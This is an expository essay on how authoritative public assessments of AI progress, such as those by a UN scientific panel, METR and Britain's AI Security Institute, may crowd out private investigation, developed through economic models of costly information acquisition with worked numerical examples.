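# How authoritative public assessments of AI progress can crowd out private investigation

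## Public monitors of AI progress and private investigators

Public monitors of AI progress assess how capable AI systems are and how quickly they are improving, and publish the results for anyone to read. Governments, AI companies, investors and journalists use these assessments. Free estimates are most valuable to readers who could not have produced their own. Measuring AI progress takes money, skilled staff and access to systems that their owners guard, so once a trusted body publishes an estimate, those who could investigate for themselves may have less reason to do so.

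Economists say that public information crowds out private information when a better public estimate leads people to gather less information of their own. Some of that loss is harmless because much private checking is duplicated, but it does harm if the public estimate is wrong and nobody is left who would notice. Applying this to AI is an inference from other fields, since no published study appears to have measured whether developers, states or analysts investigate less because a monitor does it for them.

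### The monitors in late 2026

The most official monitor is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. According to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel, the General Assembly created it by consensus in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026, from a list the Secretary-General compiled from more than 2,600 applicants. No more than two members share a nationality. According to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*, the members, whose terms run to February 2029, elected the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. Members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest, and no UN office reviews or approves their findings.

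The panel's mandate is to write an annual report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, which it presents to governments at a yearly meeting, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It can also write shorter briefs on single subjects. It sets no rules. Its mandate excludes military AI, so it gives defence ministries little information on the questions that matter most to them.

In its preliminary report, published on July 1, 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) wrote that capabilities are advancing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. Its evidence included the best score on FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, which rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026, and a finding that the length of software task that leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. The panel took the first result from Epoch AI, a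 research group that tracks test scores, and the second from METR. The General Assembly designed the panel to synthesise existing research, so it needs other people to keep doing that research. The next annual report will inform the Global Dialogue of May 2027, according to the *Preliminary Report*'s web page.

METR (the letters stand for Model Evaluation & Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that runs its own tests. Its best-known product is the time horizon: the length of task, in human working time, that an AI model completes with a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR hires skilled professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. An AI agent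 then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, in which the probability of success p falls as the human time t rises:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b · log t

The 50% time horizon is the value of t at which the right-hand side equals zero. People often take a two-hour horizon to mean that the AI works alone for two hours, but on tasks it can do, it is usually several times faster than a person. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that the AI has an even chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

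By the spring of 2026 the best models had become too capable for the test, and METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), for which METR had added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. The strongest models could now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length was doubling roughly every 3.6 months, according to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026). The models did worse on work that calls for judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

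METR also conducts assessments inside companies. On November 5, 2026, it released *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's main estimate was that Anthropic, the maker of Claude, is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. Readers had to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

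Some governments run their own monitors. Britain's AI Security Institute opened in November 2023 and tested over 30 advanced models in its first two years, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The Trends Report, the institute's first public overview, appeared in December 2025. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists its topics as cyber security, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and influence over people. During 2026 the institute has also published tests of individual models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which it tested for cyber skills. It tracks its own task-length measure for cyber work, which has also been doubling every few months.

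These monitors are less independent of one another than they may appear. METR is a partner of the British institute and gives technical help to the European AI Office, and the UN panel relies on METR's data. The same growth rate reported in three places may therefore come from a single measurement.

### Who else investigates

Three kinds of private investigator still have reasons to look for themselves: the companies that develop AI, states, and analysts outside both.

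Developers see the most, since they have the systems, the usage records and the staff who can say whether the work is going faster. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI had "not yet" doubled the speed of its research. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below a factor of two, and Anthropic added that the figure might plausibly be above two. Such an estimate requires a good deal of record-keeping, including the company's own index of model capability and data on computing power, headcount and AI use. Even reviewing that material took METR the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, with about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny. That is about half a year of one expert's work on a single company, and METR did not have to build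 the records first.

Before December 2025, Britain's institute was a private investigator for the British state, sharing its results mainly inside government and with AI companies. It became a public monitor by publishing them. Few governments could do the same. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. Even government experts mostly receive whatever test data the developers choose to share. A state that wants more has to hire scarce specialists and negotiate access.

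The analysts include academics, forecasters, investors and hobbyists, and their work can be cheap compared with the monitors'. In November 2026 the pseudonymous writer ErnestScribbler redid METR's calculation in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), including the uncertainty in the human completion times, which METR had left out. AI wrote nearly all the code, while the writer thought up the checks and wrote out the results. The writer could not test for one possible bias without more data from METR. Cheap checks of this kind rely on the monitor's own tasks and timings. Anyone who doubts those has to hire professionals and time them again, which is expensive.

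### Signals and their precision

Economists call any estimate of an unknown quantity a signal. A signal is public if everyone sees it and knows that everyone else sees it. METR's figure for Anthropic became public in this sense within hours. The Associated Press had a story out on the day of the figure's release, carried by Scripps News as *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), with "around twice as quickly" in its summary. Any developer could assume that its rivals had seen the number. A private signal is an estimate that one investigator pays for and others do not see. The private version of Anthropic's risk report comes close, though METR also saw it.

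A private estimate can be good or bad. Economists measure an estimate's quality by its precision, which is one divided by the variance of its error, so estimates that scatter widely around the truth have low precision. METR's figure for the model Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under two hours to more than twenty. One of the method's main authors, writing for METR, complained that people treat such numbers as far more exact than they are.

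Precision also settles how much weight each of two estimates deserves. Suppose a monitor announces that AI is advancing at 2.0 times its earlier rate, with a typical error (a standard deviation) of 0.5. The variance is 0.25 and the precision is 4. An analyst's own study gives 1.4, with a typical error of 1.0, so its precision is 1. If the two errors are unrelated and neither estimate leans in a known direction, the best combination is the average weighted by precision:

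(4 × 2.0 + 1 × 1.4) / (4 + 1) = 1.88

Precisions add up, so the combined estimate has a precision of 5 and a variance of 0.20. The monitor's estimate alone had a variance of 0.25, so the analyst's study achieved little for its cost. If the monitor's estimate had been as rough as the analyst's, with a precision of 1, the same study would have halved the variance, from 1.0 to 0.5. The study costs the same in both cases but removes ten times as much variance when the monitor is poor.

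An analyst who has to justify a budget will respond to the better monitor by running a smaller study, or none. This is crowding out, a fall in private precision caused by a rise in public precision. A private study that reuses METR's tasks adds even less than the arithmetic suggests, because its errors are related to METR's. Public work can also make private study cheaper or more rewarding and so encourage it, which is called crowding in. For example, ErnestScribbler could hardly have started without METR's data.

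### Why the beliefs of others matter

So far the analyst only wants to be right. Developers and states often want something else as well, which is to avoid acting alone.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry in September 2026 to slow down, arguing that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. A developer that agrees might be willing to spend six months on safety work if AI progress is really accelerating. If it slows down alone, it loses customers and researchers to its rivals, and the world is barely safer because they carry on as before. If everyone slows down, each company loses little ground. The developer therefore has to know whether progress is accelerating and guess whether its rivals believe so strongly enough to slow down too. A public announcement helps with both questions, whereas the developer's own tests help mainly with the first.

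Economists call this situation, in which each party wants to act more like the others, strategic complementarity. They write its strength as α, the weight between 0 and 1 that a party gives to what everyone else will do, with the remaining weight on the facts.

Complementarity makes a public signal more valuable than its precision alone would. If the analyst from the example works for the developer, the best estimate of the rate based on the evidence alone is 1.88. But the developer's rivals have all seen the public estimate of 2.0 and none of them has seen the private estimate of 1.4, so their decisions will on average lean towards 2.0, and a developer that wants to move with them should lean that way too. The private study therefore counts for less in the developer's decision, and the developer has less reason to buy it. A government considering limits on AI training is in a similar position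 if strict rules at home would only push developers abroad.

Not every party wants to match the others. A developer that would use its rivals' slowdown to pull ahead has the opposite incentive, and private knowledge of the true pace is worth more to it than to a developer that wants to match them. Nobody has established empirically how strong complementarity is among AI developers, or whether it holds for all of them.

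The theory grew mostly out of arguments about central banks. A central bank publishes its view of the economy, and firms and traders then set prices or place bets based on both the state of the economy and what they expect each other to do. Each of them could also pay for its own research. Since the early 2000s, economists have disputed whether a more open central bank leaves firms and traders better informed or only makes their mistakes more alike. Statistical offices eventually publish the inflation that a central bank tried to forecast, which reveals the bank's errors. The pace of AI progress has no such official figure, so a monitor's mistake could last for as long as nobody else is measuring.

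## Why a better public estimate reduces private effort

In the first models in the dispute over central banks, each firm or trader had a private signal of fixed quality, and economists worked out what would happen if the bank's public signal improved. *Information Acquisition and Welfare* (Colombo, Femminis and Pavan, 2014) instead lets people decide how much private information to gather. In its model, people gather less when public information improves. If they also want to act alike, they may cut back so far that they end up knowing less than before.

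### The model step by step

In the model, the monitor first sets the quality of its public estimate. The precision of everything publicly known, including that estimate, is τ. Each party then decides how much private precision, x, to buy. Finally, each party sees the public estimate and its own private estimate, then acts.

An action in this model is a number. For a developer, it could be the rate of AI progress that the company plans for. The ideal number is

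ideal action = (1 − α) · truth + α · average action of all parties

and a party loses the square of the distance between this ideal and the number it chose, plus whatever it spent on research. With α = 0 a party only wants to be right. With α = 0.5 it cares as much about being in step with the others as about being right.

Parties therefore set their research budgets knowing how precise the monitor's estimate will be, but not what it will be. In *The Welfare Implications of Costly Information Provision*, Colombo and Femminis (2011) defended this order of events for official statistics. They argued that a statistical office has to follow standard procedures, whereas a firm can seek only the information it needs and get it much faster. An AI developer planning next year's evaluation work similarly knows roughly how precise METR's figures are, but not what the next one will be.

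To solve the model, start from the last step. A party that only wants to be right weights its two estimates by their precision, so the public one gets a weight of τ/(τ + x). A party that also wants to match the others gives the public estimate more:

weight on the public estimate = τ / (τ + (1 − α)x)

Suppose the analyst in the earlier example works for a developer with α = 0.5, whose rivals' private studies are as rough as its own. The weight on the monitor's estimate then rises from 80% to 89%, and the developer plans for a rate of 1.93 instead of 1.88.

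### What private precision is worth

The next question is how much a party gains from knowing more. Suppose that all the other parties put a weight w on their private estimates and 1 − w on the public one. There are so many of them that their private errors cancel out in the average, which leaves

average action = w · truth + (1 − w) · public estimate

Substituting this into the ideal action gives

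ideal action = (1 − α + αw) · truth + α(1 − w) · public estimate

The party can already see the public estimate, so the truth is the only term on the right-hand side that it has to guess. The coefficient on the truth is m = 1 − α + αw, which is how far the ideal action moves when the truth moves by one unit. If everyone else relies on private research (w = 1), then m = 1 and the party needs to know the truth as much as if it were alone. If everyone else follows the monitor (w = 0), m falls to 1 − α.

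After combining its two estimates, the party is left with a variance of 1/(τ + x) about the truth, and so with an expected loss of m²/(τ + x). One more unit of private precision reduces that loss by about m²/(τ + x)². In equilibrium all parties behave alike, so w is just one minus the weight on the public estimate given above. With that value of w, the expression becomes

marginal benefit = (1 − α)² / ((1 − α)x + τ)²

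The benefit falls as x rises, because a party that already knows a lot gains little from learning more. It also falls as τ rises, which causes the crowding out.

A party keeps buying private precision until the next unit costs as much as it brings in. If every unit costs the same amount c, setting the marginal benefit equal to c and solving for x gives

x = 1/√c − τ/(1 − α)

or zero once the right-hand side is negative. Colombo and Femminis derived the same relationship for a broader class of situations.

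They also gave a reason for assuming that each unit of precision costs the same. A survey's precision is proportional to the number of people interviewed, so if each interview has a fixed price, so does each unit of precision. Much the same would hold for an AI evaluator that hires professionals to time tasks, as long as there are enough professionals to hire.

### A worked example

If α = 0.5 and c = 0.01, then x = 10 − 2τ. Precision is in the same units as in the earlier example, where the monitor's typical error of 0.5 meant a precision of 4.

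| Public precision τ | Private precision x | Total precision | Typical error of the combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 8 | 9 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 0.32 |

With no public information, each party buys 10 units of precision, at a total cost of 0.1. Each unit the monitor adds then reduces each party's own research by two units, so by τ = 5 nobody is investigating. Each party's estimate now has a variance of 0.2, twice what it was without a monitor. Above τ = 5 there is no private research left to displace, so each further unit from the monitor adds a full unit to everyone's precision, but the parties do not know as much as they did at the start until τ = 10. They also spend less on research, and any judgment about whether they are worse off has to count that saving.

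These numbers depend heavily on α. If parties only want to be right (α = 0), each unit of public precision displaces one unit of private precision, and the total stays at 10 until the monitor alone supplies 10. With α = 0.9, each public unit displaces ten private units, so private work stops at τ = 1, leaving a total precision of only 1. A fairly imprecise monitor can therefore end private investigation if everyone wants strongly enough to match the others.

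### Why the loss exceeds one for one

A party that gets one unit without effort has reason to drop one unit of its own. The second lost unit comes from the behaviour of the other parties.

Given m, a party's best choice in the example is x = 10m − τ. It wants a total precision of 10m, so it produces whatever the monitor does not supply. At τ = 1, the others put a weight of 0.8 on their private estimates, so m = 0.9. The party then wants a total precision of 9, of which the monitor supplies 1 and the party produces 8.

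Now let the monitor improve to τ = 3. If nothing else changed, the party would still want a total of 9 and would buy 6. This is the one-for-one cut. But the other parties have also seen the monitor improve, and they too have cut their research to 6 units. They now put a weight of only 0.5 on their private estimates, so m drops to 0.75. The party finds that it wants a total of just 7.5 and buys 4.5. The others make the same calculation and cut again, which lowers m further. The next rounds bring private precision to 4.1 and then to just above 4, where it settles. (In the model the parties foresee all this and go straight to 4, but the rounds make the logic visible.)

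A developer's incentive to investigate falls a second time once its rivals have started to plan around METR's figure. A private finding that the figure is too high is then worth less to the company that paid for it, even though the finding is still correct.

*Knowing What Others Know* (Hellwig and Veldkamp, 2006) had already shown the general principle in a game where people choose how much to learn before they act. If they want to match one another's actions, they also want to match how much the others learn. When others learn more, the average action follows the truth more closely, so someone who doesn't know the truth can't predict the others either and has more reason to investigate. *Information Choice Technologies* (Hellwig, Kohls and Veldkamp, 2012) traced this effect to the weight people give their private information. People with better private information rely on it more, which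 makes private information more valuable to everyone else. A monitor has the opposite effect because it leads people to rely less on their private information.

Hellwig and Veldkamp showed that there is a single equilibrium if people can adjust the precision of their private signals smoothly and each further unit of precision costs at least as much as the one before. The feedback then doesn't escalate until private research grows without limit or disappears, as it otherwise might, and in the example each round of cuts is smaller than the last.

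The formula also applies to parties that want to differ from one another, such as a developer hoping to pull ahead while its rivals slow down. Their α is negative. With α = −0.5, each public unit displaces only two thirds of a private unit, so better public information leaves everyone knowing more. Private knowledge keeps more of its value in this case because it helps a party act differently from others who rely on the monitor.

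### When each further unit costs more

Crowding out is strongest when each unit of precision costs the same. Ui (2014), in *The Social Value of Public Information with Convex Costs of Information Acquisition*, proved that if each further unit costs more than the last, parties that start from the same position cut back less. They drop their most expensive research first, and the rest is cheap enough to be worth keeping.

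AI evaluation probably gets more expensive as it goes deeper, over at least part of its range. Rerunning published tests is cheap, creating new tasks and hiring experts costs more, and a company's internal records may not be for sale.

To see how much this matters, suppose the next unit costs 0.001x instead of a constant 0.01. The two costs are equal at x = 10, so the parties again start with 10 units when nothing is publicly known. With α still at 0.5, the results are as follows.

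| Public precision τ | Private precision, constant cost | Private precision, rising cost | Total, constant cost | Total, rising cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 8 | 8.7 | 9 | 9.7 |
| 3 | 4 | 6.5 | 7 | 9.5 |
| 5 | 0 | 4.7 | 5 | 9.7 |
| 10 | 0 | 2.1 | 10 | 12.1 |

Private work still declines, but the total falls only slightly. It is lowest near τ = 3, about 5.5% below its starting value of 10, and returns to 10 when the monitor's precision reaches about 6.2. With constant costs, the parties lost half of their information.

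The quantity that separates the two cases is the elasticity of marginal cost, the percentage by which the cost of the next unit rises when a party's private precision rises by 1%. It is zero when the cost is constant and 1 when the cost is 0.001x. Ui (2022), in *Optimal and Robust Disclosure of Public Information*, used this elasticity as the measure of how far a situation lies between the strongest possible crowding out, at zero, and none. Writing ρ for it, the condition that marginal benefit equals marginal cost implies that, starting from τ = 0, the first small improvement in public information displaces private precision at the rate

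1 / ((1 − α)(1 + ρ/2))

With α = 0.5, this is 2 when ρ = 0, 1.33 when ρ = 1, and 1 when ρ = 2. An elasticity of ρ = 2 means that when a party doubles its private precision, the next unit costs four times as much. If costs rise at least that steeply throughout, a better monitor never leaves the parties knowing less, even though they want to match one another. Stronger complementarity raises the required elasticity, which is 8 at α = 0.8.

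The more alarming part of the theory, that everyone's knowledge gets worse when the public estimate improves, depends on the shape of a cost curve that nobody appears to have estimated for AI evaluation.

### When investigation stops altogether

In the rising-cost example, private precision shrinks as the monitor improves but never reaches zero, because the first bit of research costs almost nothing and is always worth something. Under the general condition in Ui (2014), parties stop investigating when the first unit costs more than (1 − α)²/τ². With α = 0.5 and τ = 5, that threshold is 0.01, which is why the constant-cost parties withdrew at exactly that point. According to *Information Acquisition and Welfare*, Szkup's (2012) slides discussing the paper by Colombo and colleagues, parties never withdraw in that paper's general model because the first unit is free.

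A company or government that wants its own estimate must pay an evaluation team's salaries before it learns anything, whether the team produces a little precision or a lot. This standing cost can end investigation well before the price per unit of precision does. In the constant-cost example at τ = 4, each party spends 0.02 on 2 units, which reduces its expected loss by 0.03, for a net gain of 0.01. If the standing cost is above 0.01, the research is no longer worth doing, although the formula without standing costs implies that the party should continue.

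The gain from keeping a team also depends on whether the others keep theirs. If everyone else closed its team at τ = 4, the remaining party would buy only 1 unit, and its net gain would fall to 0.0025. With a standing cost of 0.005, each party would therefore keep its team if the others kept theirs and close it otherwise.

Hellwig and colleagues analysed the extreme case, in which a party either pays a fixed price and learns the exact truth or pays nothing and learns nothing. Everyone investigating and nobody investigating are both stable outcomes when the price lies between (1 − α)²/τ and 1/τ. With α = 0.5 again and a price of 0.1, which is what each party in the first example spent when there was no public information, everyone investigates when τ is below 2.5 and nobody does when τ is above 10. Between those values, either outcome can persist, depending on what the parties expect of one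 another.

Private investigators therefore might not come back if a monitor got worse. Suppose that the parties all closed their teams while τ was 6, and the monitor then slips to 4. Both values are in the range where either outcome is stable. A party that reopened its team alone would spend 0.1 to reduce its loss by only 0.0625, so none would reopen first. If all of them reopened together, the same 0.1 would reduce each party's loss by 0.25.

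### When parties also choose what kind of estimate to buy

So far a party could choose only the precision of its private estimate. Real investigators also choose what to look at and in how much detail. For example, they might pay for a test that shows only whether progress has passed some danger point. *Impacts of Public Information on Flexible Information Acquisition* (Ui, 2022) lets parties acquire a signal of any form, at a cost proportional to the reduction in entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. Because uncertainty in these models is bell-shaped, halving the remaining variance always costs the same, however small that variance already is.

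Ui's main result is that more public information raises the parties' total uncertainty if and only if α is above zero, as long as they are still buying private information. At α = 0, the two kinds of information are perfect substitutes, so a party that receives one more unit from the monitor buys one unit less, and its total information does not change. When α is positive, a unit of public information is worth more than a unit of private information because it also helps the party match the others. The party therefore buys more than one unit less for each public unit it receives, and its total information falls. Ui showed that the same rule holds in the model of Colombo and colleagues when the cost of precision is constant.

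The freedom to choose makes the loss larger. Total precision in the example was 10m with constant costs. With entropy costs it is 10m², where the cost parameter is set so that total precision again starts at almost 10 when there is almost no public information. The total therefore falls with the square of m as others turn to the monitor. At τ = 1 it is 7.9, compared with 9 under constant costs. Private investigation ends at τ = 2.5 instead of 5, which leaves a total precision of 2.5, about a quarter of the starting level.

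The result may not hold when α is above 0.5, because some levels of public information then allow more than one equilibrium. In one of these, the parties gather little private information, but they gather more as the monitor improves because each expects the others to do the same. The rule also does not hold when costs rise with precision. In the rising-cost example, with α at 0.5, the total began to recover once τ passed about 3, while every party was still doing its own research.

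### Where the model fits AI badly

The derivation assumes so many parties that their private errors cancel out and no single party can move the average. But only a handful of companies build the most capable AI systems, and few governments have institutes that can test them.

Jiménez (2010), in *Coordination Incentives for Information Acquisition with a Finite Set of Players*, analyzed the case of two players. If they care moderately about matching each other, Hellwig and Veldkamp's principle holds, and each wants to know more when the other does. If they care strongly enough, the principle reverses. A player who wants above all to match the other hardly uses its private information, whatever it has learned. The other player can then match it most safely by learning little, and learns even less when the first player learns more. Jiménez argued that the reversal can occur with any finite number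 of players, though the results approach Hellwig and Veldkamp's as the number grows.

Jiménez's game has no monitor, so the paper does not establish how much private investigation a better public estimate would displace in a small group. But the second cut in the worked example happened because each party wanted to know less when the others knew less. Among a few developers who are very anxious to stay together, that effect may be weaker than the formula implies, or may even reverse. The first cut doesn't depend on the number of parties, since even a developer with no rivals would investigate less if the public estimate already provided some of the information it needed.

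The model also treats the parties as identical, while real parties face very different costs. The crowd in the constant-cost example might include an outside analyst whose cost is 0.04 per unit of precision and a developer whose cost is 0.0025 because it already has the records. With no public information, the analyst buys 5 units and the developer buys 20, while the typical party buys 10. At τ = 3, the analyst buys only 0.5 and the developer still buys 11. At τ = 4, the analyst buys none and the developer buys 8. If costs do differ in this way, a good monitor would first crowd out the investigators who have no stake in the company they are investigating.

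The formula also assumes that everyone is trying to learn the same number. "The pace of AI progress" covers mathematics, software, cyber attacks, scientific judgment and more. A party that no longer needs to measure one of these may move its budget to another. The formula would include the loss of private precision about the first but not the gain in the second.

Finally, the parties in the model know exactly how precise the monitor is, but readers of AI assessments do not. The overconfidence that METR has complained of would lead parties to cut their private effort too far. Suppose the monitor's true precision is 1 but everyone believes it is 3. In the constant-cost example, each party then acquires 4 private units instead of 8 and believes its estimate has a precision of 7. The actual precision is about 3.8, because each party also gives the monitor's figure too much weight when combining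 it with its own information. If the parties had known the monitor's true precision, their estimates would have had a precision of 9.

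## When less private investigation is a loss and when it is a saving

In the constant-cost example, the monitor left everyone knowing less but cut each party's research spending from 0.10 to zero. Whether that is a net benefit depends on how much harm the parties' mistakes do and who bears it. Economists have debated this since 2002, and at first they didn't count the savings on research.

### When private information is fixed

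Morris and Shin's *Social Value of Public Information* started the argument with a model in which private research is fixed. In that model, a better public estimate always helps if the parties have no useful private information, but it can make matters worse if they have some.

Economists call the model a beauty contest, after Keynes's comparison of the stock market to a newspaper competition in which readers win by picking the faces that other readers will pick. Each party wants to be right and also to be closer to the crowd than the others are. One party can only get closer than the others at their expense, so these gains and losses add up to zero. The remaining loss to society is the squared distance between decisions and the truth, weighted by 1 − α. Each party therefore has an incentive to match the others, even though matching in itself brings no overall benefit.

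That makes them lean too heavily on the public estimate. In the form in which Ui restates the result, a slightly better public estimate increases the average squared error if α is above 1/2 and

τ < (2α − 1)(1 − α)x

Suppose that α is 0.8 and each party has 10 units of private precision, which it can't change. With no public information, the mean squared error of their decisions is 0.10. If a monitor with a precision of 1.2 is introduced, the parties should give it a weight of 11% to be as accurate as possible. Because they also want to match one another, they give it 37.5%, and the mean squared error rises to 0.156. The error returns to 0.10 only when the monitor's precision reaches 6.

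Svensson replied in 2006 that Morris and Shin's model was "actually pro-transparency, not con", because better public information does harm in it only under very special circumstances. The expression (2α − 1)(1 − α) is never larger than 1/8, so an improvement can hurt only while the public estimate is less than an eighth as precise as a typical private one. A public estimate is also always better than none if it is at least as precise as the private ones. Central banks have large research staffs, so their estimates probably meet both conditions. Colombo and Femminis report that Morris and Shin, writing with Tong, defended the practical relevance of their result that same year.

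The condition is more likely to hold for AI monitors than for central banks, at least where developers are concerned, because a developer could well know the pace of its own progress eight times as precisely as an outside body does. Most governments have so little information of their own that the condition could hardly apply to them.

### Counting what the parties save

Colombo and Femminis (2007), in *The Social Value of Public Information with Costly Information Acquisition*, kept the beauty contest but let each party buy private information at a constant price per unit of precision. They found that better public information then raises welfare, however strongly the parties want to match one another, as long as a unit of public precision costs no more than a unit of private precision.

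The constant-cost example (α = 0.5, c = 0.01) shows why. The total loss in the last column is research spending plus half the mean squared error, the weighting used in the beauty contest at this α.

| Public precision τ | Mean squared error | Research spending | Total loss, error weighted 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.10 |
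| 10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.05 |

Decisions get worse as τ rises to 5, by slightly more than the loss of knowledge alone would explain. At τ = 3, the parties know enough to keep the mean squared error down to 0.14, but they rely so heavily on the monitor that the error is 0.16. The total loss still falls, because each unit of precision from the monitor saves every party 0.02 in research and adds 0.02 to its squared error, which has only half weight in the loss. The net gain is 0.01, equal to the price of one unit of private precision. Colombo and Femminis's formula gives the same gain for every α, because stronger complementarity increases the savings along with the errors.

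The monitor also costs money. In their model a tax on every party pays for it, so its price per party should be compared with the price of private precision. If 50 parties share a monitor, one unit of its precision can cost 30 times as much as a private unit and still be cheaper per party. The monitor can be worth having even if it costs more per party than private precision. If nothing else is publicly known, under their formulas the limit is about 1.1 times the private price when α is 0.5, and about three times when α is 0.9.

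When the monitor is cheaper, the best policy in this model is to make it so precise that nobody else investigates, which looked like the worst result in the previous section.

In 2014 Ui showed how much this depends on the constant price. If each further unit of private precision costs more than the last, then for some values of α a better public estimate reduces welfare. Parties facing such costs cut back less, so they save less, and the harm that Morris and Shin found is no longer outweighed. If the elasticity of marginal cost is a constant ρ, harm is possible once α exceeds

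(1 + ρ/2) / (1 + ρ)

This threshold is 0.75 when ρ = 1 and 0.67 when ρ = 2, and it approaches Morris and Shin's 0.5 as costs get steeper. Steep costs therefore protect private knowledge, but they also remove much of the saving that offsets its loss.

Even where harm is possible, it may be small. In the rising-cost example, where the next unit costs 0.001x, raising α to 0.8 puts the parties above the threshold. Their total loss then rises from 0.0700 to 0.0706 as τ goes from zero to about 0.35, and returns to 0.0700 before τ reaches 0.75. At α = 0.95, the loss peaks at about 12% above its value at τ = 0.

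According to Ui, if costs are based on entropy, harm begins at a lower α than in Morris and Shin's model, because crowding out is so strong. But with these costs, improving a very poor public estimate always helps, because the parties are spending far too much on their own research, so publishing nothing is never the best policy.

### Efficient acquisition

Colombo, Femminis and Pavan brought these cases under one test in 2014. They compared the value of a better public estimate when private research stays fixed with its value when the parties adjust their research. As Ui reports the result, crowding out lowers the value of public information if and only if the parties were already investigating less than is efficient, meaning less than a planner concerned with everyone's welfare would choose. Dropping a unit of investigation is a loss in that case, because it would have benefited society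 by more than the resources it used, and a saving if the parties were investigating more than is efficient.

A party can investigate less than the efficient amount even if it makes the best possible use of what it knows. Szkup gives three reasons why private and social incentives to investigate diverge.

One factor is scatter, or how far individual decisions spread around their average. A party with better private information makes less erratic decisions. If erratic decisions hurt other people, the party's research benefits them, but the party isn't rewarded for that benefit and so does too little research. In a beauty contest, a party gains when the others are erratic. Its research takes that gain away from its rivals, so on this count the parties do too much research.

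The wish to match what others do also matters. *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information* (Angeletos and Pavan, 2006) compares how much parties coordinate to how much coordination would be best for society. Parties that coordinate too much put too little weight on their private information and have too little reason to acquire it.

Finally, a party may react too weakly to the truth even when it is certain of it. A developer that would bear only part of the damage from an accident might slow down less than it should if it learned that progress had doubled. Because it would do little with that knowledge, it won't pay much to get it.

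In the beauty contest, scatter and the wish to match have opposing effects. In the constant-cost example with no public information, each party buys 10 units of precision, while the efficient amount is 7.1. The value of a little public information at that point comes entirely from reducing this overspending. Once τ passes 2.5, the parties investigate too little, and crowding out reduces the monitor's value. Just below τ = 5, another unit of public information would be worth 0.02 if private research stayed fixed, but the parties' cutbacks halve that value.

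In Llosa and Venkateswaran's (2013) model, firms set prices and choose how much to learn about the economy. A policy that corrects the firms' market power can leave everyone worse off because it can also worsen the distortion in their incentive to learn. Public information can also leave everyone worse off by crowding out private information.

Colombo and Femminis considered activities such as pollution, where each party's action harms the others and each has reason to act differently from the others. Even so, the parties align their actions more than is good for society, and more precise public information reduces welfare by aligning them further. Racing AI developers might resemble polluters in this respect, though nobody has shown that they do.

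### When outsiders bear the errors

The beauty contest model counts only the losses of its participants. When a central bank misjudges inflation, the firms that relied on its forecast suffer a good part of the damage. But if AI developers misjudge how fast AI is improving, much of the damage could fall on people who have no evaluation budget and no say in the matter, such as users of software that a new model can break into.

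Suppose that outsiders bear three quarters of the damage from each party's error, so squared error has a weight of 2 instead of the 0.5 it has in the beauty contest. The parties ignore the outsiders, so they behave exactly as before. The table also splits the mean squared error into the scatter of decisions around their average and the error of that average, which all the parties share.

| Public precision τ | Scatter around the average | Error of the average | Mean squared error | Total loss, error weighted 2 |
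|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Now the loss grows by a third as the monitor's τ rises from 0 to 5, and having a monitor is worse than having none until τ passes about 6.7. By Colombo, Femminis and Pavan's test, the parties investigate too little at every τ in this range. With no public information, they do 10 units of private investigation, when 14.1 would be efficient.

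With constant costs, and while private research continues, a monitor switches from helping to hurting when the weight reaches (1 − α)/α, which is 1 in the example. The beauty contest's weight of 1 − α is always smaller, which is why Colombo and Femminis never found any harm. At α = 0.8 the switch comes at 0.25, so when parties care strongly about matching one another, a small number of exposed bystanders is enough for the losses to outweigh the savings.

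Rising costs weaken the result considerably. With the same weight of 2 and α back at 0.5, the parties in the rising-cost example continue most of their research. The total loss never rises more than about 5% above its starting level, and having the monitor is better than having no monitor once τ passes about 4.1.
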